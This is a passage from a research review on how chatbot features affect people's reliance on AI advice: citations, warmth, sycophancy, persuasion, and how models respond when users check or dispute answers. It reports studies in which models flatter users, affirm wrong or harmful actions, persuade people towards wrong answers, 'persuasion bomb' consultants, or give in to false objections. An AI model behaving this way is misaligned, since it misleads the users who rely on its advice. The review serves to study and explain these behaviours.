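Participants checked the citations for only 193 (about 10%) of the 1,976 answers that had any. They trusted those answers less, but this doesn't show that checking lowered their trust, because people who already doubted an answer had more reason to check it. ChatGPT wrote each answer before the researchers searched for pages that matched it, so even the relevant pages were not the source of the answers. Still, a reader can open a link and find that it is irrelevant, which isn't possible when a chatbot merely names an authority.

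### Better choices or just more trust?

The next table uses the experiments that recorded decisions to show whether each signal helped people tell right answers from wrong ones or only changed how often they followed the model.

The first two columns of figures show, in percentage points, how much each signal changed the shares of right and wrong answers that people followed. The last two show how those changes would affect the number of good decisions per 100, first with a model that is right half the time, as in these experiments, and then with one that is right nine times in ten.

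| Signal | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Good decisions, model right 50% | Good decisions, model right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources (Kim and colleagues) | +6 | −10 | +8 | +7 |
| Reminder to verify, law questions (Bo and colleagues) | +5 | −12 | +9 | +6 |
| Explanation (Kim and colleagues) | +11 | +5 | +3 | +9 |
| Shaded words (Villavicencio and colleagues) | +6 | +6 | 0 | +5 |
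| Percentages for each step (Villavicencio and colleagues) | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| One uncertainty score (Villavicencio and colleagues) | −6 | +3 | −5 | −6 |
| Answer withheld, law questions (Bo and colleagues) | −8 | −19 | +6 | −5 |
| Highlighted words, law questions (Bo and colleagues) | −14 | −18 | +2 | −11 |

Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The last column assumes that people would react to a better model in the same way. For the law questions, a decision counts as good if the person follows helpful advice or rejects unhelpful advice, even if their final answer is wrong.

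Only sources and the reminder moved both kinds of decision in the right direction. The case for sources is stronger because they give people evidence from outside the model. The reminder was the same under every answer, so it is harder to explain why it would help people choose between answers, and its result comes from only two questions.

Explanations and shaded words mainly made people more accepting of the model's advice. Researchers usually treat this as a danger. Greater acceptance achieves little when the model is wrong half the time, but it would be useful with a model that is right nine times in ten. By contrast, highlighting words and withholding the answer look helpful when half the advice is bad, but would do harm with a good model.

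Marking uncertain words in red made people more accepting in one experiment and apparently less so in the other. Bo's participants committed to an answer before they saw the marked text, and a key showed which colours meant "uncertain". Participants in the medical experiment did not commit to an answer first and could adjust how much of the shading they saw. Either difference might explain the results, so predicting how people will react to marked words in a new product would be risky.

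Random citations raised trust without good reason, since they can't help anyone choose between answers unless people open them. The risk cards also changed trust, but nobody has tested whether they change which answers people follow. Relevant sources are the most promising of these signals, but their benefit probably depends on people opening them. Kim's participants, who had nowhere else to look, opened links for about a quarter of the answers that had them. Ding's participants, who asked their own questions, checked only about one in ten.

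## How warmth, agreement and persuasion change reliance

Confidence labels, warnings and links are meant to help readers judge an answer. A chatbot's manner also affects whether people follow its advice, even when that manner has little to do with how good the advice is. Suppose the man with double vision had written that he thought his symptom was harmless. The reply could discuss his case in everyday language (conversational form), express sympathy (warmth), say he was probably right (agreement), or give reasons for one course of action (argument). Friendly chatbots often combine all four, but each can occur without the others, so a sympathetic reply could still have told him to go to hospital.

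### Conversational form

A reply that picks up the details of a question suggests that the system has understood it, even when its facts are wrong.

Liao and Sundar (2026), in *Chat but Verify*, tested how conversational style affects trust with 477 people who thought they were helping to try out a new health assistant. Each person sent it a prepared question and received false information, written more conversationally for some people than for others. People trusted the more conversational version more. According to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, this happened even with absurd claims, such as that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. Liao and Sundar suggest that conversation weakens people's usual assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. That is a poor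 reason to believe a claim about cancer, because being better at detecting emotions wouldn't make the claim more accurate.

The experiment also tested ways of prompting people to verify the answer. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, a second had to click a button that checked the answer against evidence, a third could click the button if they wished, and a fourth had no such tool. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, not among those who saw the icon. Nearly half of those with a choice clicked the button, and they may have been more sceptical to begin with. Every answer was false, so the experiment can't show whether checking would have raised trust in true ones.

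Chatbots increasingly ask clarifying questions before they answer, which makes the exchange more like a conversation between people. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to make three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock, with a list of strict requirements. One of the three replies met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. For example, a reply might suggest a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when it had to be installed within a week. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences.

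| | No questions first | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct replies unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty replies unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The two groups reported similar general trust, so a trust questionnaire would have missed this change in behaviour.

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable. Replies that followed questions matched people's stated preferences, while replies to the other group used randomly chosen options, which gave that group more reason to ask for changes even when a reply met every requirement. But personalisation does not explain why people overlooked errors close to what the chatbot had asked about. They accepted 60% of replies with such an error, compared with 43% of those with an error elsewhere, and pointed out the error less often (23% versus 37%). For example, people who were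 asked who should install the lock may have assumed that the chatbot had dealt with the installation properly.

Suspecting an error made little difference unless people identified it. When Zheng and colleagues later explained the errors, some participants said they had suspected something was wrong but hadn't known what. These participants had left the faulty paragraph unchanged 90% of the time, compared with 92% for those who had noticed nothing.

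### Warmth in tone and in training

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines a model's warmth as the degree to which its replies lead users to infer good intentions. Warmth is therefore relevant to benevolence, one of Mayer and colleagues' three grounds for trust, but is not direct evidence of ability.

*The Decision to Verify* tested whether a chatbot's tone affects which answers people accept. The 199 participants answered six difficult factual questions, such as which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. The chatbot suggested the right answer to three questions and a wrong answer to the other three, and participants could search the web. The chatbot's warm version gave the same information as the neutral one but opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis and emotional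 language.

Warmth raised the odds that a person would agree with a wrong answer by a factor of 2.1. It raised the odds of agreeing with a right answer by a factor of 1.9, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance. The paper concludes that warmth amplifies overreliance, but its figures fit at least as well with the view that warmth makes people more likely to agree whether the answer is right or wrong.

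Warmth had no detectable effect on how often people checked answers or on how many questions they got right. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. The difference in tone was also modest, with participants rating the neutral chatbot's warmth at 4.8 out of 7 and the warm one's at 5.7. The paper describes mixed earlier findings. In one study, warmth did not make people more accepting of chatbots. In another, people trusted an extroverted LLM financial adviser more although its guidance was worse.

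This experiment changed only the tone, but developers who train a model to be warmer may change its content too. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher used GPT-4o to rewrite about 3,700 chatbot replies in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve the meaning and facts. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared them with the original models on questions about medicine, trivia, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

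The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average, although the abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points. The gap was about 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 12 points when the user expressed sadness. In the paper's example, a warm model sympathizes with a user who feels down and thinks the Earth is flat, and agrees that it is.

Retraining alone does not seem to explain the errors. The researchers also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies, and these did about as well as the originals or better. Instructing models to be warm, without retraining them, had smaller and less consistent effects. The researchers don't claim that every method of making a model warmer would reduce its accuracy, and large companies may use methods that avoid the problem. The study compared whole models, so it doesn't show that a chatbot's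 friendly replies are more likely to be false than its neutral ones.

### Agreement with the user

An adviser's agreement is some evidence for a user's view if the adviser reached that view independently, but a chatbot that has just read the user's opinion is not independent. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse.

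Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models affirmed what users had done or planned to do. They used three sets of messages:

- **General advice.** On 3,027 questions, the models affirmed the user's action 48% more than people did.
- **Personal conflicts.** The researchers took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and chose only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models affirmed 51% of them.
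- **Harmful acts.** On 6,560 statements about acts such as deception or forgery, the models affirmed 47%.

The paper's main result is that AI affirms users 49% more often than humans do. This figure matches the average of the three figures above, so it is probably a difference in percentage points. If so, the models affirmed about 87% of the actions in the general advice questions, compared with 39% for people.

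A model's agreement with a user can be hard to notice. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who had deceived their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that the actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. It never said the user was right, and its academic wording sounded neutral.

Even a sycophantic model's agreement may carry some information. Suppose half of all users who describe a conflict are in the right, and a model affirms 90% of them and 51% of the others. A user it affirms then has a 64% chance of being right, and a user it criticises has an 83% chance of being wrong. The 90% is invented, but criticism from an adviser that usually agrees deserves more attention than its approval.

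Cheng and colleagues then studied the effect on users in three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that did one or the other. The table shows how much ratings on a seven-point scale differed between participants who received affirming replies and those who received critical ones.

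| | Imagined conflict, tone also varied | Imagined conflict, stated source also varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.0 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

In letters to the other person, 50% of those who had received affirming replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received critical ones. People also rated the affirming replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the two experiments for which the paper gives percentages, people who had received affirming replies trusted the AI's ability 6–8% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

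The first experiment compared a warm, human-like style with a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no detectable difference to either judgement in the table. In the second, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. These participants rated it more highly than those who thought an AI had written it, but affirmation influenced both groups about equally. Affirmation had more influence on people who saw the adviser as objective.

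None of these experiments included a group without advice, so they can't separate the effect of agreement making people surer of themselves from that of criticism making them less sure. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and the critical model gave them the worse advice. Apologising is not necessarily the better decision for someone whose partner has treated them badly.

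The human comparison is also disputed. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng accepted the main findings but questioned their interpretation. Meng objected that highly rated online comments may not resemble real social interactions, in which humans "are also likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

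Cheng and colleagues replied, under the same title, that the right comparison depends on the role people expect AI to play. They had compared AI's judgements with those of people who had no stake in the conflict because users often see AI as a neutral outsider. Paid online raters gave similar results, but how a chatbot compares with a user's friends "remains an open question". The choice of comparison affects how to interpret the 49%. If friends flatter just as much, a person who asks a chatbot instead of a friend gets no worse advice, though they may mistake it for a neutral opinion.

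### Sycophantic advice compared with no advice

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave each of 1,510 Americans ten tasks from a set of 30, such as investing money, estimating a tax bill or sharing $3 with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning and then decided, either straight away or after chatting with a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and either behaved normally or followed hidden instructions to be more sycophantic.

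The normal chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet chatting with it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by about a fifth. The gap should have widened if users had taken those considerations at face value, as 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed predicted it would. On tasks with a correct answer, the chat also made decisions slightly more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations.

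Of the considerations the more sycophantic chatbot raised, 77% supported the user's leaning. With this chatbot, the gap was about the same as without a chat, so the extra sycophancy removed the benefit but did not make people more extreme than deciding alone.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect chatbots to take their side and adjust for it. A user who hears two arguments for sharing the money and one against may still learn from the one against. Consistent with this, the chats narrowed the gap more for people who used AI at least weekly, who may know better what to expect. But a narrower gap is not always an improvement, because many of the tasks depended on personal preferences and had no right answer.

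These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, since in both studies people stayed closer to their original view when they received more agreement. But the affirming replies in the conflict experiments mentioned the other person's perspective less often than the critical ones did, whereas more than a third of the considerations from Conlon and Schwardmann's normal chatbot opposed the user's leaning. People may also find it harder to allow for flattery when the subject is their own behaviour towards someone they know. The chats also narrowed the gap on the moral tasks among the 30, but sharing $3 with a stranger has little bearing on a person's self-image.

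### Why user ratings can reward bad advice

Companies train models partly on what users like. Users usually rate a reply before acting on it, so they know whether it was pleasant and fitted their own view, but not how the advice will turn out. If a chatbot talks someone out of apologising, they may lose a friend weeks later and never connect the two. A model trained to earn high ratings learns to write the kind of reply that pleased this person.

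Users might counter this by rating sycophantic replies lower, but they often fail to recognise them. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues frequently described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Others seem to choose such models for reasons other than the quality of their advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that most people who had a choice picked a sycophantic AI over more balanced ones because the conversation was easy and they felt understood.

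However, people don't always want more agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann found that users rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and enjoyable than the normal one. The differences were very small, but in the opposite direction from those found by Cheng and colleagues, who compared an affirming model with a critical one. Both of Conlon and Schwardmann's models tended to agree. People may like agreement up to a point and then find it excessive.

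Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their tasks to 102 other models, including some of the leading ones of September 2026. All of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but the average gap had not grown since 2024. User ratings may therefore explain why models remain sycophantic, but they don't seem to be making models more sycophantic.

### Argument aimed at persuading

Unlike warmth or agreement, an argument gives users something to evaluate, and a true claim should be easier to argue for than a false one. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this protects people from being misled. In the main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. The rest chatted with a persuader, either another person or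 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The persuader tried to steer them towards the right answer on about half of the questions and the wrong answer on the others. Human persuaders also earned money when they succeeded.

| Share of answers that followed the persuader | Claude | Paid human |
|---|---|---|
| Steering towards the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Steering towards the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

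People resisted wrong answers more than right ones, but they were worse at telling the two apart with Claude than with a human persuader. Each question had only two answers, so the table also implies that people got about 71% right with Claude and 75% with a human. They scored lower with Claude because its persuasive advantage was larger when it was misleading them. Claude would have been the better adviser if the persuaders had usually been right. With honest persuaders nine times in ten and the same reactions, people would have scored about 85% with Claude and 83% with a human.

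Claude's influence faded during the quiz, while the human persuaders' did not. The researchers attribute this to participants discovering that Claude was unreliable. Claude was misleading participants half the time, so the result doesn't suggest that people would tire of an honest adviser. The researchers' analysis of the chats suggests that Claude persuaded people partly by expressing more conviction than the human persuaders did.

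LLMs can also out-persuade professionals. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI changed people's attitudes by 5.9 percentage points more than 19 professional canvassers did, although the typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations. AI also raised more in real donations. By contrast, people in Maier and colleagues' lottery experiment who discussed a donation with ChatGPT gave no more than anyone else. But ChatGPT was there to talk the decision through, whereas the AI in the 2026 study was trying to raise money and gave people concrete facts about what a donation would achieve.

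The same persuasive ability can correct mistaken beliefs. Harvard School of Public Health's *Talking to AI can reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes two experiments in which 2,190 Americans told ChatGPT about a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Three rounds of counterargument weakened the belief. But being persuaded of the truth does not necessarily make people better at recognising it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), 67 people discussed with an AI system whether news items were real or fake. Their accuracy rose by 21% on average while they had its help, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy on new items had fallen by 15%. With so few participants, that decline needs confirmation.

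### When a warm manner helps

Like explanations, a manner that makes people accept more advice, whether right or wrong, is useful if most of the advice is right. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, clarifying questions raised acceptance of correct replies by 15 percentage points and of faulty ones by 13. If a chatbot were right nine times in ten, the same increases would lead people to accept about 13 more correct replies and one more faulty one per 100 replies. The harm could still outweigh the benefit if the faulty reply concerned the dose of a medicine.

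Little evidence supports the idea that warmth is most valuable when the right advice is unwelcome. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment on tone, people who read criticism in a warm style were about as willing to repair the conflict as those who read it in a neutral style. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that flattery and validation made opposing arguments easier to accept.

Warmth may have more effect on whether people ask for advice at all. Meng warned that making models less sycophantic could also make them seem less empathetic and put people off using them. Someone who expects a lecture about their drinking may never mention it to a chatbot, and so get no advice about it. This is a reason for the chatbot to stay sympathetic, but not to tell the person that they drink a sensible amount. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such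 as replies from skilled therapists, though they consider it an open question whether this would preserve both warmth and accuracy.

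## What happens when users check or dispute an answer

When a user checks or challenges an answer, the model may find a mistake, defend a wrong answer or abandon a right one, and the user must work out which has happened.

### How often people question an answer

Most experiments on scrutiny give people prepared questions, but Biswas and Lin studied real conversations. They collected 489,283 pairs from 98,007 conversations, each pair being a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. Nearly two thirds of the pairs came from conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity shared publicly between April 2023 and October 2025. The rest came from Americans who agreed to let researchers collect their ChatGPT conversations.

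A language model labelled the users' replies as accepting, checking or challenging. Requests for confirmation counted as checking, and messages that both checked and challenged counted as challenging. Replies that simply carried on the conversation counted as accepting, whether or not the user said they agreed. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the 368,644 answers that contained a claim or recommendation someone could check.

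That is a good deal of scrutiny, but it isn't a reliable estimate for chatbot users in general, because people may share a conversation publicly when the chatbot makes a striking mistake. The records also don't show what users did outside the chat. Someone who looked up an answer elsewhere and found it correct would count as accepting it, while someone who found it wrong might come back and count as challenging it. One person reviewed a sample of the model's labels, agreeing with 89% for checking and 92% for challenging. Nobody else labelled the same messages, and nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed.

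Users questioned answers far more often in some conversations than in others. In the top tenth of the 18,847 conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. If every answer had had the same 28.7% chance of being questioned, fewer than 3% of these conversations would have reached that rate. Users who had just questioned an answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next one, mostly because they were in conversations where users questioned many answers throughout. Within the same conversation, the difference was close to zero or a few points, depending on the method.

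Scrutiny also varied by task. Conversations that began with a request for technical help were in the top tenth for scrutiny 14.0% of the time, compared with 12.4% for those seeking information and 5.2% for those about writing. Part of the difference is probably that a program crash shows the user at once that the advice didn't work, while a weak paragraph is easier to miss.

The wording of the answers made less difference. Biswas and Lin estimate that when answers expressed uncertainty, users checked them about 10% more and challenged them 4% more, relative to accepting them. In technical conversations, uncertain wording went with 8% more checking but 14% less challenging, again relative to accepting. Perhaps a user who would object to "this is a driver problem" responds to "this may be a driver problem" by asking how to find out. When people were seeking information, refusals to answer went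 with nearly three times as much challenging and almost twice as much checking.

These are correlations, and a model may hedge most where people would have questioned the answer anyway. Neither the wording nor the task predicted individual replies well. Features of the answer scored 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction, while the topic, type of request and position in the conversation together scored 0.59.

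### Authority without a link

Users often had little to check. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of the answers appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Answers that appealed to an authority were hardly more likely than others to contain an address.

The true gap is probably smaller. The program that searched for appeals to authority was right in about two thirds of the cases that a reviewer examined, which would reduce the 31.9% to about 21%. It may also have missed some appeals. The saved ChatGPT and Gemini conversations have no separate record of sources, so users may have seen links that the researchers could not. Perplexity's records do keep sources separately, but about 40% of its answers with citation-like wording still had neither a link nor a saved source.

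Users scrutinized answers with web addresses more than answers without them. The ratio of checking to accepting was about 1.7 times as high, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was about 1.9 times as high. Citations raised trust in experiments, but models may provide links mainly when a question is disputed or a user has already asked for evidence, which could explain the extra scrutiny. A link also gives users something to object to.

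Biswas and Lin's labels end with the user's reply. They don't show whether the user was right to object or whether the model's next answer was better.

### When the model defends its answer

In research published in 2026, Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied how GPT-4 responded when 72 Boston Consulting Group employees tried to validate its work. Walsh describes the study in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. The consultants had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts, about 60 per person, and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies.

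When consultants asked for clarification or justification, GPT-4 added statistics and other information to support its original conclusion. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* notes that users had not asked for much of this material and that its volume could overwhelm them. If consultants pressed further, GPT-4 apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. After more questions, it combined claims about its credibility, further arguments and attempts to build rapport, such as calling itself and the consultant "we". The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

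Apologising while keeping the conclusion is probably the most misleading of these replies. A consultant who reads "You are correct in your assessment" may think the model has taken the objection into account, when it has changed only a detail.

The evidence is weaker than the name suggests. Downes (2026) points out that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and doubts that the business task had a single correct answer. He also argues that a model asked to validate its answer will naturally defend it, as a student might when questioned by a professor. A human analyst with a sound recommendation would also answer questions with more figures.

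The researchers didn't compare how GPT-4 defended good and bad recommendations, so they can't show that its defence was a problem. If it gave up bad recommendations more readily, its persistence would have been a useful sign of a good one. They also had no comparison group in which human advisers answered the same objections. Classifying GPT-4's replies doesn't show whether they changed anyone's final recommendation, so it can't establish what Randazzo told Walsh, that users are persuaded or "beaten down" into accepting the output.

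Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) and Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You* give a much larger sample of 244 consultants. This may be a wider group that included the 72 who tried to validate the output. The findings on how GPT-4 responded to validation come from those 72.

### When the model abandons a right answer

Other research has found the opposite problem. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an experiment in which models reversed about 46% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?", and their accuracy fell by 17% on average.

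More recent figures are lower, though they come from different tasks. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4–11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" When the user asserted something false, they changed 15–34%, and 13–27.5% of judgements went from right to wrong. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave in to false objections in 18% of trials.

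Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including several from 2026. They replayed the same conversation with and without one line of objection, and asked the model to answer again in both versions. Because models sometimes change an answer even when nobody has objected, the effect of the objection is the difference between the two versions.

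The researchers first used 240 short moral questions, each about whether an action was wrong or acceptable. The table shows, in percentage points, how much two kinds of objection increased the share of changed answers.

| | User is fairly confident of the opposite view | User mildly disputes the answer without giving a view |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38 | +5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +26 | +4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13 | +22 |
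| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +3 | +15 |

Users can object by asking "Are you sure?" or by stating an opinion. GPT-5 mini looks far more compliant than Sonnet 4.6 on one of these objections and firmer on the other, while Claude Opus 5 hardly yielded to either. Across ten of the models, a model's rank on one was almost unrelated to its rank on the other, so a user can't tell from one "Are you sure?" how a model will react to a stated opinion.

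Objections had the most effect when models were uncertain to begin with. Huang and Zhang had each model answer every moral question 21 times before the test. An objection's effect was 37 to 40 points larger on questions where those answers were fairly evenly split than on questions where all 21 agreed. But all 21 answers agreed on most questions, so those questions still accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models most affected by a stated opinion.

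The moral questions had no agreed right answers, so a model that changed its answer had not necessarily made a mistake. Huang and Zhang therefore also tested six of the models on arithmetic problems. The models had to follow two numbers through several rounds of a small program and determine whether one of the numbers ended above a threshold.

Two models responded very differently when users objected. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out a new calculation in 15% of its replies when there was no objection. It did so in 70–91% of replies to most of the politely worded objections, and about nine in ten of those recalculations ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 often just changed its answer, and did so 98% of the time when it showed no new working after an objection. When the user stated the opposite view, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. A single figure for how often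 models change their answers would not distinguish Sonnet's corrections from cases where Haiku simply gave in.

### Why models hold firm in one case and yield in another

The contrast with the consultant study arises partly because researchers measure different things. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* notes that many studies record only whether a model changed its answer, and so miss apologies that leave the answer unchanged. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) recorded both verbal concessions and changed answers. One small model, OLMo-2 7B, began about 80% of its replies to an objection by conceding to the user, but changed only about 20% of its right answers to wrong ones. It is therefore not unusual for a model to concede in words but keep its conclusion, as GPT-4 did with the consultants.

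The task matters too. In a multiple-choice test, a model has to name one option again, so any change is obvious. A business recommendation rests on many judgements, so a model can concede several of them and still recommend the same brand.

Whether the user offers another answer also affects whether the model changes its own. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for each city. When the model could see its first answer and received no advice, it never changed that answer. When it was told that another model had chosen the other option, it changed its answer 39% of the time. Hiding its first answer raised that rate to 85%.

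Kumaran and colleagues found that contrary advice lowered the model's confidence two to two and a half times as much as they calculated it should have, given how accurate the other model was said to be. Advice that agreed with the model raised its confidence by about the right amount. The same model can therefore keep an answer too readily, because seeing that answer raises its confidence, and also change it too readily, because it gives contrary advice too much weight. When a user asks for a justification, the first answer stays in view and the request adds no evidence against it. The consultants' requests may often have worked this way, though Gemma 3 is a different model and its task was much simpler.

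Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, used small open models and short factual questions to more fully separate the effect of objecting from the effect of suggesting another answer. On 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly twice, asking again up to three more times corrected two errors, and starting a new chat corrected none. Supplying the right answer corrected 75–95%. But supplying a plausible wrong answer also led models to change right answers, so a model's agreement was weak evidence that the user's suggestion was true.

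Lee's results look more favourable to a simple challenge. He told models, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how much they could write before answering again. When limited to about 70 words, Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers and changed 8% of its right answers to wrong ones. With a limit of about 750 words, it corrected 43% and changed 14% to wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 66% to about 72%.

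The two studies' results probably differ because they used different kinds of questions. Lee's models chose from four options and could reason about them, while Tran's had to recall a name or a fact and answer briefly. A model that has learned the wrong fact can't recover the right one by thinking longer. Both studies used much smaller models than most people consult, so the pattern is more useful than the exact rates.

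Developers could train models to resist objections, but *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that discouraging models from giving up right answers without new information can also make them worse at correcting wrong answers in response to evidence. Lee saw a similar effect when he adjusted Qwen3-4B's internal activity to make it firmer. The model stopped abandoning right answers, but the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8% to 1.5%.

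### How much a second answer reveals

If a model keeps its answer when questioned, that is evidence the answer is right only if the model keeps right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and when asked "Are you sure?" the model keeps 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. It then keeps 72 right answers and 14 wrong ones, so an answer it keeps has an 84% chance of being right (72 of 86). It changes 8 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so an answer it changes still had a 57% chance of being right (8 of 14).

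If the user instead consults an outside source that confirms 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, it confirms 76 of the 80 right answers and 2 of the 20 wrong ones.

| What the user does | Result | How often this happens | Chance that the first answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | | 80% |
| Asks "Are you sure?" | Model keeps its answer | 86% | 84% |
| | Model changes its answer | 14% | 57% |
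| Consults an outside source | Source confirms the answer | 78% | 97% |
| | Source doesn't confirm it | 22% | 18% |

When a question has only two possible answers, a user who always adopts the model's second answer will be right 78 times in 100, slightly less often than if they had never asked for it. A user who keeps the first answer when the source confirms it, and otherwise switches to the other one, will be right 94 times in 100.

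Lee gives a general rule for when an objection improves a model's accuracy. If *c* is the share of wrong answers the model corrects and *k* is the share of right answers it abandons, an objection helps when the model's initial accuracy is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). Here that threshold is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%, so an objection slightly lowers the accuracy of a model that starts at 80%. This condition is harder to meet for more accurate models. For an objection to help a model that is right 95% of the time, the model has to correct wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it abandons right ones.

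Asking a model repeatedly adds little evidence that its answer is right, though a consultant who receives five confident replies may feel that the evidence is mounting. If each reply were independent, a second firm answer would raise the chance of being right from 84% to 87%. The real gain is probably smaller, because the model's earlier defence of its answer is still in the conversation when it replies again.

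Some models do better than the one in the example. In one of Huang and Zhang's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given a written solution to the arithmetic problem, presented as its own. After one of the objections, it abandoned 6% of the correct solutions and 57% of those that contained an error. If 80% of its answers were right to begin with, an answer it kept would be 90% likely to be right, and one it abandoned 30% likely. Challenging this model would therefore be useful, at least on problems it can work through again. But the model was also more likely to stick with a wrong answer when given a full written solution than when given only a number, so someone still has to read the working.

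### Which challenges are worth making

Asking only "Are you sure?" is most useful when the model can redo the work, as with a sum or a piece of code, and shows the new working. The user can then look for the step that changed. If the model merely apologises and switches its answer, or repeats its conclusion more confidently, the new reply deserves little weight. When the model has to recall a fact, asking again is unlikely to help, and the model may repeat the error in a new chat.

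Proposing an answer ("Isn't it 20 mg?") tends to be a poor test, because the model may agree whether the proposal is right or wrong. Asking the question without revealing the expected answer is safer. A user who has evidence, such as a label or a test result, should supply it, since the model can hardly consider what it hasn't seen. But if the model then agrees, the reason to believe the new answer is the evidence, since the model's agreement adds little.

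Allowing the model to say that it doesn't know may be more revealing. When Tran offered this option, Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 94% of the questions it had got wrong twice and 62% of those it had got right twice. If 80% of its initial answers were right, about 96% of the answers it still gave would be right. However, it would decline to answer about two thirds of the questions, including most of those it could answer correctly. These results come from a small model and a small set of trivia questions, and larger models may use the option differently.

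Asking for sources is useful if it leads to something the user can examine. The consultant study likewise recommends checking facts outside the chat, as well as asking for neutral, academic replies and having a separate AI system criticise the output. That system would be less helpful if it had learned the same mistakes. Links have the same weakness when the model copied its errors from the linked page. If that page confirms 60% of wrong answers instead of 10%, confirmation raises the chance that an answer is right from 80% to only 86%, hardly more than a firm reply does.

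Users don't have time to look up every sentence, but asking the model a follow-up question can be worthwhile even when the reply is weak evidence. ChatGPT might have answered yes to "Could this be a stroke?" even if the symptoms were harmless. In the Swiss man's case, though, that reply included a danger that the first answer had left out, and a doctor could have examined him for it.

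## How control over the decision changes reliance

Checking and challenging advice only help if the user can still decide what to do. The man with double vision could, but someone who lets a software agent manage their email hands over some decisions before the agent starts.

Decision control consists of five separate powers.

| Power over | The person has it when | The person lacks it when |
|---|---|---|
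| Whether advice appears | They open a chatbot and ask | An AI answer appears above their search results |
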